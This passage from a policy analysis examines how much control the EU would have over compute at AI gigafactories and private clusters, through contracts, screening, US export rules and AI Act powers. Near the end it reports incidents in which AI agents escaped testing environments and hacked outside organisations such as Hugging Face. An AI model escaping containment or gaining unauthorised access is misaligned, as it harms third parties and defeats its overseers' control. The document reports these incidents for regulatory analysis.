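Five years have about 43,800 hours, so the public buyers would have the equivalent of

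200 million ÷ 43,800 ≈ 4,600 chips

running the whole time, or about 11% of a site with 40,000 chips. The Union's half comes to about 2,300 chips. On JUPITER, the Union can allocate time worth up to 12,000 chips.

The actual public share depends on the prices in the winning bids, and no bidder has published its prices. Each consortium must offer an hourly price for every type of chip, and the Joint Undertaking adjusts these prices for the chips' performance before comparing them. Cheaper bids score better. The table shows how the public share in phase 1 changes with the price, assuming the EU and the states each spend the planned amount and the site has the minimum number of chips.

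| Price per chip-hour | Medium site: chips bought | Share of 25,000 | Large site: chips bought | Share of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | 4,600 | 18% | 9,100 | 23% |
| €2 | 2,300 | 9% | 4,600 | 11% |
| €4 | 1,100 | 5% | 2,300 | 6% |

A consortium may install more chips than the minimum, but the EU will not pay more for them. If a large site opened with 80,000 chips, the public share at €2 would fall from 11% to less than 6%.

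Only part of this time is suited to training models. EuroHPC JU divides the services it wants into three layers: direct access to the chips, a managed platform for developing models, and ready-made AI models and services for users such as public administrations and small companies. At a large site, 60% of the time in the first contract is for direct access and the managed platform, and 40% is for ready-made models and services. The buyers can change this mix by up to 10%. At €2 per chip-hour, the 60% suited to training is equivalent to about 2,700 chips.

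Ready-made services may also cost more. If they cost €4 per chip-hour and the rest costs €2, the average price is

0.6 × €2 + 0.4 × €4 = €2.80,

and the public share of a large site falls to about 8%.

**The 17% limit.** At each large site, the EU will pay €200 million in phase 1 or 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, whichever is less. To receive the full amount, a consortium has to spend at least

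€200 million ÷ 0.17 ≈ €1.18 billion

on equipment, which includes chips, storage, networks, racks, their cooling and software, but not the building. That is about €29,000 per H100-equivalent at a site with 40,000 of them. If newer chips brought the figure down to €20,000, the equipment would cost €800 million and the EU could spend at most €136 million.

The limit also keeps the public share to about a third of the site in most cases. If the states only match the Union, the public buyers spend at most 34% of the equipment cost. They could get 34% of the computing time only if the consortium sold every hour of the five years at a price that just covered its equipment. For €1.18 billion of equipment and 40,000 chips, that price is

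€1.18 billion ÷ (40,000 × 43,800 hours) ≈ €0.67 per chip-hour.

The consortium also has to pay for electricity, staff, the building and loans, and it will probably not sell every hour, so it has to charge more. As the price rises, the same public money buys a smaller share of the computing time. The states could raise the share by paying more than the Union, but the extra money would have to comply with EU state aid rules.

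The public share could grow in phase 2. The June slides set a ceiling of €2 billion for all public purchases at a large site. At €2 per chip-hour, that would buy about 23% of the time on 100,000 chips over five years. But the EU could pay its half, €1 billion, only if the equipment cost at least €5.9 billion, and the Joint Undertaking estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost €4–5 billion or more. Even if €4 billion went entirely on equipment, the EU could pay at most €680 million. If the states matched that, the public share would be about 16%.

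### Who may use the Union's time

The Governing Board sets the conditions for the Union's time at a gigafactory, by the vote of large and small member states described earlier. Under Article 12b, users must be in an EU member state or in a country associated with the Digital Europe Programme, Horizon Europe or the Connecting Europe Facility. Access is free for

- public bodies;
- companies working on research and innovation projects funded by one of those programmes, or holding a Seal of Excellence, an EU quality label for good proposals that the budget could not cover;
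- small and medium-sized companies and scale-ups developing their own innovations.

The Board must also reserve some computing resources for EU-funded research projects and give them priority in the queue. The Union can offer free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models, if they win an EU-wide competition. A consortium like EUROPA could therefore train a later model at a gigafactory at public expense.

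The states decide how to use the computing time they buy. As at JUPITER, a team that the Joint Undertaking rejects can apply to a state instead.

The Council of the EU told the Board to write specific rules for strategic projects and for projects related to security, but it did not repeat in Article 12b its rule that projects on AI-optimised supercomputers must be "trustworthy and ethical". The Board could still use its general power over access conditions to adopt a safety test in advance, as it could for AI Factories.

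The consortium would have little reason to resist an instruction to remove one project from the Union's time, because the Joint Undertaking could give the same hours to someone else and the consortium would still be paid. But the project might not have to leave the building. Suppose a company in Lisbon is training a model on 1,000 chips of Union time and the Joint Undertaking withdraws its access. The company could ask the consortium for 1,000 chips as a commercial customer. At €2 per chip-hour, they would cost

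1,000 × 24 × €2 = €48,000 a day,

or about €2.9 million for a 60-day run. That is a serious expense for a small start-up but not for a large AI developer. The company could continue from its last checkpoint, perhaps without moving its files to another site. To prevent this, the EU would need some control over the consortium's own customers, which the time it has bought does not provide.

At a gigafactory with several sites in one country, the Union buys computing time only at the largest, so it would have no time of its own at the other sites to withdraw from a project. If the sites are in different countries, the Joint Undertaking divides its purchases among them. For example, a large gigafactory with 40,000 chips in one country and 10,000 in another would receive €160 million of EU money for the first site and €40 million for the second.

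### If the public buyers leave their hours unused

The public buyers might try to pressure the consortium, perhaps because it refused to stop a commercial customer's training run. Their mildest option would be to stop using the computing time they had bought.

The public buyers are purchasing hours, which the consortium will schedule alongside its other customers' work, and no particular servers belong to them. If they submitted no jobs, no chips would have to stop, because the scheduler could give the idle ones to commercial customers, possibly including the one the EU wanted to stop.

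The public buyers would probably still have to pay for computing time they left unused. The tender describes the purchase as guaranteed and the payments as covering services "procured and available", which suggests that the consortium only has to keep the capacity ready. But according to the June slides, the consortium can claim payment each quarter for services it has "delivered", and whether an unused hour counts as delivered depends on the detailed terms. If the buyers did have to pay, they could resell the hours, because the terms described in the slides include a right to "allocate, resell, sublicence or commercially redistribute" their time.

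The opposite tactic would be to use all the hours at once. At €2 per chip-hour, the public buyers would have 200 million hours, enough to fill all 40,000 chips at a large site for 5,000 hours, or about seven months. In theory, they could run climate simulations on every chip and leave none for commercial customers during that time.

In practice, the consortium could refuse. It must provide a single block of chips for very heavy work, such as training a large model, only "on a best-efforts basis" and by mutual agreement. It will also have promised capacity to commercial customers and would not want to break those contracts.

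### If they stop paying or terminate

The rules for suspending payments or ending the contract belong in the model Framework Contract, whose terms bidders accept when they submit a tender. EuroHPC JU lists this contract in Annex 3 of the tender specifications, but the published annex contains only a title. According to the summary in the June slides, the EU courts have exclusive jurisdiction over disputes, including those about termination. The summary does not mention any right for the buyers to suspend payments or services, or list the grounds for termination.

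Other documents give two possible grounds for termination. Before the tender, EuroHPC JU said that a consortium would probably face penalties or even termination if it did not complete the phases it had agreed to build. Under the tender, the contract may also have to end if a contractor comes under the control of an ineligible country or a company from one. Neither ground covers a consortium that builds its site on time, stays under European control and rents chips to a developer with a dangerous model.

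A breach of EU law might be a third ground, since the consortium must comply with the AI Act when carrying out the project. But the Joint Undertaking would have to show that the consortium, and not just its customer, had broken the Act.

The EU's standard service contracts usually let the buyer suspend a contract to investigate suspected fraud or irregularities. They often also let the buyer end a framework contract when it no longer needs new services, but specific contracts already signed stay in force. If the gigafactory contract follows that pattern, the Joint Undertaking could refuse to buy more but would still have to pay for phase 1.

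**Stopping payments.** At a large site, public payments of €400 million over five years come to €20 million a quarter. The consortium claims this money after each quarter, so a two-month training run could start and finish before the public buyers received a bill they could refuse to pay.

If all 40,000 chips were busy at €2 per chip-hour, the site would earn about €700 million a year, and public payments would be 11% of that. The consortium could stop serving the public buyers and sell their hours to others. If those hours sold for only €1.50, it would lose €20 million a year, or about 3% of its income.

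The threat would be more serious at a site with few customers. If the consortium sold only half its hours, the public payments would be about 23% of its income, and it would have trouble finding anyone else to buy the time. Its lenders may have counted on that money, since the purchase is meant to make the site less risky to finance. But lenders who took over a failing gigafactory would want the chips to keep earning money, so even bankruptcy might not end the training run.

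The Joint Undertaking could ask for a broad right to suspend payments whenever it had safety concerns. That would weaken the financial security it is trying to offer, because a bank would lend less against income that the buyer could stop at will. A narrow right, limited to failure of a specified safety test, would worry lenders less. Open Future cites a related argument by the economist Daniela Gabor that a state may lose some of its ability to direct investment when it designs policy around what private investors need.

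If the public buyers ended the contract without valid grounds, the consortium could claim damages in the General Court. After one year at a large site, the buyers would still owe €320 million for 160 million hours. If the consortium resold those hours at €1.50 each, it would receive €240 million and could claim the remaining €80 million. The court could take years to decide, and the site could stay open throughout.

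Nothing in the June slides prevents the consortium from reselling the capacity and continuing to operate. The slides do include a rule that it may use the chips only to build that gigafactory and may not transfer them without the agreement of the Joint Undertaking and the other public buyers. This would stop the consortium from shipping the chips elsewhere, but not from renting them out where they are.

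Termination could leave the EU with less control. The contract contains the restriction on moving chips and the detailed arrangements for public oversight of the site, and some of these may end with it. At JUPITER, by contrast, the Joint Undertaking would still own the machine after ending its agreement with Jülich and could move it to another host.

**Withholding the second phase.** The public buyers have a stronger negotiating position in phase 2 because they have not yet promised the money for it. They can decline to sign the next Specific Contract without breaking the first. For a large site, phase 2 funding could be as much as €1.6 billion, four times the phase 1 amount, with half from the EU and half from the states. The tender also makes later phases conditional on the consortium meeting its contractual objectives and obligations.

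The Joint Undertaking could therefore offer to buy more computing time on the condition that the consortium agrees to suspend any customer whose model fails a safety test. A consortium that needed public money to expand might accept, but one with plenty of commercial customers could refuse and pay for the expansion itself. The two sides would have to agree before a dangerous training run began, because negotiating a contract could take longer than the run.

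## Private customers and American chips inside a gigafactory

At €2 per chip-hour, the public buyers will hold about 11% of the computing time at a large gigafactory in its first phase. The consortium can sell the rest, subject to a few site-wide restrictions, most of which concern foreign influence. These restrictions give public authorities some say over an American cloud company that rents chips there, but almost none over a European developer training a dangerous model. The US government has a separate form of control, because most of the chips will probably come from American companies.

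### Three decisions that need public approval

The consortium manages the site, but in Article 12b(18) the Council of the EU listed three matters that need explicit approval in advance from the Public Governance Body, the panel of Commission and funding-state representatives:

- access agreements with entities from third countries that might raise concerns about the Union's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security;
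- substantial changes to the site's legal and financial structure or control, such as a new ultimate owner, a major financial restructuring or the relocation of critical assets outside the Union;
- a significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

The body can reject a proposal in any of these areas but cannot impose its own decisions. For example, it could stop the consortium from selling the site to a Gulf investment fund, and probably from moving servers to Norway, which belongs to the Joint Undertaking but not to the EU. It cannot order the consortium to cancel a customer's contract. Prices, scheduling and the choice of most customers fall under the consortium's "management and operational autonomy", which the Council protected in the same paragraph.

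The Council did not define what counts as a change in strategic purpose. Switching 40,000 chips from AI to cryptocurrency mining would surely count. Leasing all the commercial capacity to one AI lab is harder to classify, because EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) allow a site to start with a "limited and controlled" group of direct customers if it has a plan to widen the group later.

According to the tender and EuroHPC JU's June slides, the body also monitors the site's finances, the types of users and how the consortium screens them, and it can ask about planned changes in ownership. If it finds the screening too weak, it "may suggest additional measures". The consortium could decline, but it would have a reason to accept if it hoped for public money in phase 2.

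The Council left room for stronger control in Article 12b(17), which requires "effective and proportionate scrutiny and control" over the whole gigafactory, including capacity the Union has not bought. The Joint Undertaking could therefore include in the Framework Contract, which serves as the hosting agreement, a right to suspend any customer whose model threatens the Union's security.

A consortium could object that the Council chose three matters for public approval and left everything else to management, so a fourth power over ordinary customers would make its autonomy meaningless. But the Council guaranteed that autonomy in the paragraph on the Public Governance Body, and in the separate paragraph on the contract it asked for "control" as well as "scrutiny". A right to suspend one customer for two weeks on specific security grounds is probably proportionate, but a right to reject any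 customer for any safety reason probably is not.

Article 12b(17) is an instruction to the people drafting the contract, and does not by itself allow the Commission to order a site to stop a job. The June summary of the contract's security terms covers chips, data and the three approvals, but includes no right to suspend a customer.

### A US cloud company as anchor customer

An anchor customer is a large customer whose long-term purchases make a site financially viable. Suppose an American cloud company wants to rent 20,000 of a large site's 40,000 chips for five years and resell the computing time to its own customers. At €2 per chip-hour it would pay

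20,000 × 8,760 hours × €2 ≈ €350 million a year,

more than four times the €80 million a year that the public buyers would spend.

EuroHPC JU exempts anchor customers from several conditions that apply to the rest of the site, including the requirement that operational data stay in the EU under the jurisdiction of a member state. The exemption covers an anchor customer's own capacity and the services it sells on that capacity. The customer is responsible for the data in its part of the site, but the consortium must still prevent leaks and unauthorised access in the underlying infrastructure.

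The consortium also keeps control of the core infrastructure. Qualified staff of the hosting entity, or of the EU-controlled company that leads the consortium, must operate it from within the Union. Technicians in Europe could therefore disconnect the American company's racks. But if the company runs its own software on those racks, the consortium may be unable to see or cancel an individual job. To stop a single user, it would then have to either ask the American company to act or cut off many other users too.

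The company needs approval for its lease only if the agreement "might raise concerns", and the Council did not specify who makes that judgement. Since the consortium screens access requests, it would presumably decide which agreements to send to the Public Governance Body, even though it wants €350 million a year from this customer. If the body did see the lease, the company's nationality alone would be a weak reason to refuse it, because the tender names hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as possible anchor customers. The body would have a stronger reason if the lease let the company's staff in America read other users' data.

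The company could also sign through an Irish subsidiary and argue that the subsidiary is not an entity "from" a third country. The better reading is that ultimate control matters, because the Council used that test when it defined cooperation agreements with third countries, and because foreign companies could otherwise easily avoid the rule. But the Council did not repeat the test in its rule on access agreements, so the Framework Contract should explicitly treat subsidiaries under foreign control as third-country entities.

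The body may be unable to withdraw its approval of the lease. The Council required approval of "proposed" agreements and included no procedure for withdrawing it. The details may be in Article I.18 of the Framework Contract, which EuroHPC JU cites as a basis for the approval.

Under general EU law, a public body can usually revoke a decision obtained with false information. It generally cannot retroactively cancel a lawful decision that gave someone rights. It has more freedom to end an approval for the future, especially if the approval came with conditions or an expiry date. Even if the approval ended, the lease would remain a private contract. If the consortium ended the lease, the American company could claim damages, unless the lease made continued public approval a condition.

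The body therefore has its best chance to get useful terms before it approves anything. For example, it could approve the lease for one year at a time, or insist on a clause requiring the American company to suspend a named user within 24 hours. A request for more chips or a longer lease would probably count as a new proposal and give the body another chance.

### Screening the cloud company's own customers

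EuroHPC JU requires the consortium to screen users of the entire facility "without exception", explicitly including capacity that an anchor customer manages or resells. The American company's customers must therefore be screened even though the company has operational autonomy.

The tender describes gigafactories as open to a global user base, but the June slides limited this to users from "like-minded countries", meaning those whose companies may bid. Besides the EU, these include the other Participating States, countries associated with the relevant EU programmes, OECD members and countries with certain technology partnerships. A lab in Shenzhen would presumably be excluded, even as a customer of the American company.

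The American company knows who its customers are, but the consortium may not. The company could send the consortium a list of them, though it might resist this for commercial reasons, or it could screen them itself and let the consortium audit the results. A shell company in Singapore, which has a digital partnership with the EU, might pass the screening either way.

Bidders must describe their screening system, which EuroHPC JU assesses under the award criteria, while the number of chips and the location of the site are pass-or-fail conditions. A bid with mediocre screening could therefore still win if it did well enough on other criteria, such as price.

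Screening also checks mainly who the user is. A consortium can verify a company's address, owners and sanctions status without learning what its model can do.

### The argument over foreign customers

European companies had asked for tighter limits before the tender opened. In March 2026 the European AI Forum, an association representing more than 3,000 AI companies, asked the Governing Board and the Commission to exclude any consortium in which non-European cloud giants hold a dominant position (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). It also wanted the sites to reserve capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small companies and researchers. Under its proposal, any allocation to a non-EU entity would need prior approval and would have to serve European strategic interests.

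The Joint Undertaking accepted part of this. The company that leads each consortium must be under EU control, and the Union's own computing time is for users in the EU and associated countries. But only foreign access agreements that might raise concerns need approval, and the consortium can sell the remaining capacity to large foreign customers. The Joint Undertaking allows these sales for financial reasons. It expects specialised cloud providers to support "early operational readiness and commercial viability", particularly in phase 1. In return, bidders must set out a time-bound plan to bring in more European customers.

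In September 2026, Open Future criticised this bargain because the customers with enough demand to make the sites viable will probably include the same technology companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Bidders must show that they have potential customers, for example through letters of intent, but these need not be European. Open Future also cites the Commission's impact assessment for its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, according to which data-centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts repay the investment faster.

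Research on demand supports the criticism. *Built for Purpose* (2025), by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, concluded that only leading AI labs such as OpenAI, xAI and Google generate workloads on the scale that gigafactories hope to attract. Europe had one such lab, Mistral, so the foundation thought it "highly improbable" that a single lab could fill a site, and preferred many smaller clients. A consortium that needs one large customer quickly is therefore likely to look to the United States.

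*AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), published by ICLE, an American law-and-economics research centre, argues against strict limits. AI labs and large cloud companies have already signed multi-year contracts for much of the most advanced capacity, and smaller European buyers have to accept the market price. ICLE argues that a categorical sovereignty rule would therefore hurt European users more than the foreign providers it excluded.

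The point about cost is reasonable, but a site that depends on one foreign customer is harder for public authorities to influence. If the Commission wanted a user removed and the American company disagreed, the consortium would have to choose between a customer paying €350 million a year and public buyers paying €80 million. The European AI Forum's proposal would reduce this problem, but because it would give European companies priority, it would do nothing about a dangerous project run by one of them.

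### A European developer with a dangerous model

Suppose a French-owned developer in Lyon rents 8,000 chips directly from the consortium for 60 days. At €2 per chip-hour, this costs

8,000 × 60 × 24 × €2 ≈ €23 million.

Halfway through the training run, the developer's tests show that the model can help someone plan a biological attack. The developer informs the Commission but wants to finish the run, add safeguards and sell the model for drug research.

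None of the three approvals applies, because the customer is European, the gigafactory's owners have not changed, and the site is meant for training large models. The developer also passes the screening. EuroHPC JU requires stronger security for sensitive workloads, such as defence research or simulations of critical infrastructure, but those rules protect the work from outsiders and do not limit what the developer may train.

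| Power | US cloud company | Developer in Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of access agreements | Applies before signing if the agreement might raise concerns | Does not apply |
| Approval of changes in structure or control | Applies if the company tries to take over the site | Applies if the developer tries to take over the site |
| Approval of a new strategic purpose | Unlikely to apply | Does not apply |
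| User screening | Covers the company and its customers | Covers the developer, which passes |
| Monitoring by the Public Governance Body | May lead to suggestions | May lead to suggestions |
| Union "scrutiny and control" | Depends on the Framework Contract | Depends on the Framework Contract |

The body might gain some power if an American company bought the developer during the training run. A later request for more chips could then count as a proposed agreement with a third-country entity, and the body could refuse it even though the model would be no more dangerous than before. The developer could probably still finish its 60 days, because the original agreement would no longer be a proposal.

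If the consortium shared the Commission's concern, it could stop the run the same day. Cloud providers usually reserve the right to suspend customers for illegal or harmful use, and a gigafactory's commercial terms will probably contain something similar. If the consortium disagreed, the Commission would need a law that applies to any data centre in Europe.

### American chips under a European contract

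A consortium may buy chips from European suppliers or suppliers in like-minded countries, but no European company offers a real alternative to Nvidia at this scale. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain American hardware, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

These letters followed the EU–US joint statement on trade of 21 August 2025. In it, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. It also planned to adopt security requirements in line with those of the US, to keep the technology from reaching "destinations of concern". The US agreed to try to make exports easier once the requirements were in place. *What the US-EU $40 Billion Chip Deal Means*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, describes both the purchase figures and the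 security commitments as provisional, and notes that the EU received no guarantee of supply.

In June 2026 EuroHPC JU told potential bidders, in preliminary slides, that the Framework Contract would refer to this deal. A consortium that bought American processors would have to ensure compliance with "any restrictions imposed by the USA" on the gigafactory's use of them, in line with the joint statement. Without the text of the final contract, it is unclear whether the clause survived. If it was removed, the consortium would still be subject to American export law, but breaking that law would not automatically breach its contract with the EU.

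If the clause did survive, the Joint Undertaking and the consortium could disagree about its scope. Under a broad reading, the European contract would oblige the consortium to follow every future American restriction. The consortium might then have to obey an American rule that stopped the developer in Lyon, even though the same contract gave the EU no right to stop that developer. Under a narrow reading, the reference to the joint statement limits the clause to preventing chips and computing power from reaching countries such as China. The narrow reading makes more sense, because the Joint Undertaking would hardly agree to enforce American rules that nobody had written yet.

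The clause is also hard to reconcile with the tender, under which a gigafactory's infrastructure should be immune from "extraterritorial interferences". A consortium can keep its data in Europe and deny American agencies access to its systems, but any Nvidia chips it uses remain subject to American export law. EuroHPC JU only encourages European chips, mainly in phase 2. It is stricter about software and expects each site to be running a European-controlled stack within four years of opening.

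### What US export rules allow

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export rules for advanced chips. The rules cover chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips manufactured in Taiwan, and they continue to apply after a sale. The seller may need a licence to ship a chip, and its owner may later need one to send it to another country or transfer it to someone else in the same country. BIS can use licence conditions to restrict who uses the chips, require records and check where the chips are.

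BIS can also add a company to its Entity List. Suppliers then need a licence to send that company anything the rules cover, and BIS often refuses to grant one. A civil fine for a violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, which would be very large for a shipment of 40,000 chips.

European buyers cannot rely on the present rules lasting. In January 2025 the US government announced a worldwide licensing system that would have treated ten EU countries, including France and Germany, as close allies while limiting sales to the other 17. It abandoned the plan in May, days before most of it was due to apply. *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, from Tom's Hardware, later reported on rules that would tie large purchases of American chips to investment in the United States, and questioned why other countries would commit to Nvidia's technology if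 the conditions could change at any time. A consortium bidding now has to plan for phase 2 without knowing what conditions Washington will set when the consortium orders those chips.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls traditionally covered the movement of goods, so a Chinese lab that could not import Nvidia chips could still rent them abroad. On 19 November 2026 the US government restricted this with a rule that requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

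A gigafactory should rarely need such a licence, since its own screening would presumably exclude Chinese companies. The main danger is that a Chinese lab rents chips from the American anchor customer through a shell company. Under the European rules, the Public Governance Body could suggest better screening. The US government could fine the companies involved or restrict their supply of chips, which would give the consortium a stronger reason to check who controls the shell company.

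Whether the rule covers chips that are already installed depends largely on which act needs the licence. If a licence is needed to ship chips to a data centre, BIS would have trouble applying the rule to those that arrived earlier. If a licence is needed to use the chips for Chinese customers, the rule covers older chips too. This could matter for a private data centre in Europe that filled its racks in 2025, but it hardly matters for the gigafactories in the tender, because the Joint Undertaking has not yet selected any. Most of their chips will probably arrive after the rule's effective date, so BIS can attach its conditions before the chips leave the supplier.

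The rule does not affect the developer in Lyon, because it concerns Chinese access to computing power and the developer's model is dangerous for other reasons. The US government could stop the developer only by issuing a new rule or by putting the developer or the consortium on the Entity List.

### Chips that are already running

Even with a suitable rule, American officials could not simply switch off a chip in France. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. The officials would need the consortium to obey. If it refused, they could block deliveries of new chips and spare parts, and restrict technical support and software updates.

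The existing chips would keep working for a long time. In the 54-day training run described earlier, Meta counted 148 interruptions caused by faulty GPUs on a cluster of about 16,000. If every one of those chips had needed replacing, the losses over a year would have been

148 ÷ 16,000 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 6%.

At the same rate, a site with 40,000 chips and no spare parts would lose about 2,500 in its first year. The developer in Lyon would lose about 80 of its 8,000 chips in 60 days, and the consortium could replace them with chips from elsewhere on the site.

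A threat to cut off future chip supplies is much more serious. A large gigafactory that opens at the minimum size has to add 60,000 H100-equivalents in phase 2. A consortium that still needs to get them from American suppliers would probably drop one customer if the US government insisted. Withholding public money for phase 2 is a weaker threat, because a successful site could borrow money more easily than it could find another source of comparable chips.

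The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American laws, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover American chip controls. The Commission could propose adding them, but a consortium would then have to choose between breaking European law and losing its supplier.

The Joint Undertaking could try to gain some control over the chip supply. Under Article 12b(21), it may set up framework contracts for essential components such as advanced AI processors, and gigafactory consortia may buy through them. If it secured chips that were otherwise hard to get, it could offer them only to consortia that accepted the safety-test condition suggested earlier for phase 2 money. But a consortium that could get enough chips directly from Nvidia would not need to accept the condition.

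## A private cluster in Europe: what the EU can do without owning it

The developer in Lyon could also rent chips from a data centre that has no contract with the EU. Mistral, a French company that develops large language models, has such a cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The Joint Undertaking owns none of the chips there, so the Commission has to rely on laws that apply to every company.

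### Mistral's chips near Paris

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 Nvidia GPUs for its data centre, according to Laurent (2026), in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*. The chips are GB300s, from the Blackwell generation, and the site has a capacity of 44 megawatts (CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*). If one Blackwell chip does the training work of about 2.25 H100s, as in the estimate for Domyn's cluster, Mistral's loan pays for

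13,800 × 2.25 ≈ 31,000 H100-equivalents.

That is more than JUPITER's 24,000, and more than the 25,000 with which a medium gigafactory may open.

Accounts differ on how much of this was running in 2026. In May, w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) called Bruyères-le-Châtel an existing 40-megawatt training site. Nvidia describes the site as still under construction but reports that Mistral's first deployment, with 18,000 GB200 systems, is operational. The GB200 is a slightly older model than the GB300, so the two sets of chips may be separate purchases. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, 44 megawatts would not power both sets, so some are probably elsewhere or have yet to arrive.

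Mistral uses its chips for its own models and also sells computing time. In July 2026, Microsoft agreed to use part of Mistral's European capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars (La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026)). The deal covers training and running models, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft и Mistral обменяются моделями и ИИ-инфраструктурой в Европе* (2026).

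In August, Mistral sold multi-year computing capacity, before building it, to the chip-machine maker ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and the French public financial institution Caisse des Dépôts (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*). Caisse des Dépôts is a public body buying time on private chips, as the Joint Undertaking will do at a gigafactory.

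### What the Commission can demand from a model's provider

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its main powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which the Commission publishes online.

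| Article | Power | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The Commission must state its purpose and set a deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary | The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a committee of member-state representatives |
| 93 | Request compliance or risk mitigation, or ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate; for mitigation, an evaluation must have raised serious concern about a systemic risk |
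| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, makes the power to evaluate quite intrusive. The Commission can require access to a model's weights (its parameters) and to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logs of what the evaluators do.

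The same regulation lets the Commission take urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do so only if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it finds, on an initial assessment, that the provider has broken the Act. But the Commission adopted the regulation under two articles that authorise it to set out procedures for evaluations and fines, so a provider could argue in court that the Commission had used a procedural regulation to give itself a new power.

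The Commission has no staff who can stop a job at Bruyères-le-Châtel. If Mistral ignored a request under Article 93, the Commission could fine it, but only after sending preliminary findings and giving it at least 21 days to reply. For any company with annual turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million. A 60-day run on 31,000 H100-equivalents at €2 per chip-hour uses computing worth

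31,000 × 60 × 24 × €2 ≈ €89 million,

so a developer might accept a €15 million fine in order to finish. The maximum fine for Microsoft would be more than $8 billion. For both companies, losing the right to sell the model in the EU could cost far more than the computing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). Such requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

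OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents hacked outside organisations during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

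On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission is known to have used its new powers only to request information. In mid-October, more than ten weeks after enforcement began, it was still collecting information about the summer's incidents.

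The AI Office is also short of technical staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Office can appoint outside experts, including members of a scientific panel of 60 specialists. The panel can also alert the Office to a dangerous model.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 package of changes to the AI Act, mostly concerns rules other than Articles 91 to 93. It postpones the requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and from 2 December 2026 it bans systems that generate sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Articles 91 to 93 carry no amendment marks in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July.

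### Whether these powers reach a model in training

The AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced ones. The threshold is 10²⁵ calculations during training, according to the European Commission (2025). If each H100-equivalent performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, Mistral's 31,000 would reach the threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ (31,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 810,000 seconds, or about nine days.

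A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing such a model, as the Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office could therefore learn about a large training run while it was under way, and probably sooner than the Joint Undertaking would learn what a user of JUPITER was building.

It is much less clear whether the Commission could stop the run. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, reads this as excluding both pre-training, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, and the later training that refines it. A recital reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports this reading because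 it extends the exclusion to research and development aimed at a product.

The Commission takes a broader view. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) start a model's lifecycle at the large pre-training run. In September 2026 the Commission said that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks from that point until the model is retired (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). It also believes OpenAI should have reported an incident in May in which its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, an outside service.

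The lawyers Soares and Constantin consulted are less sure. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described the Act as product legislation and saw no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries as a test of the same question. The models in those cases had at least affected real organisations, so a model in Lyon that has never left its cluster would be a harder case for the Commission.

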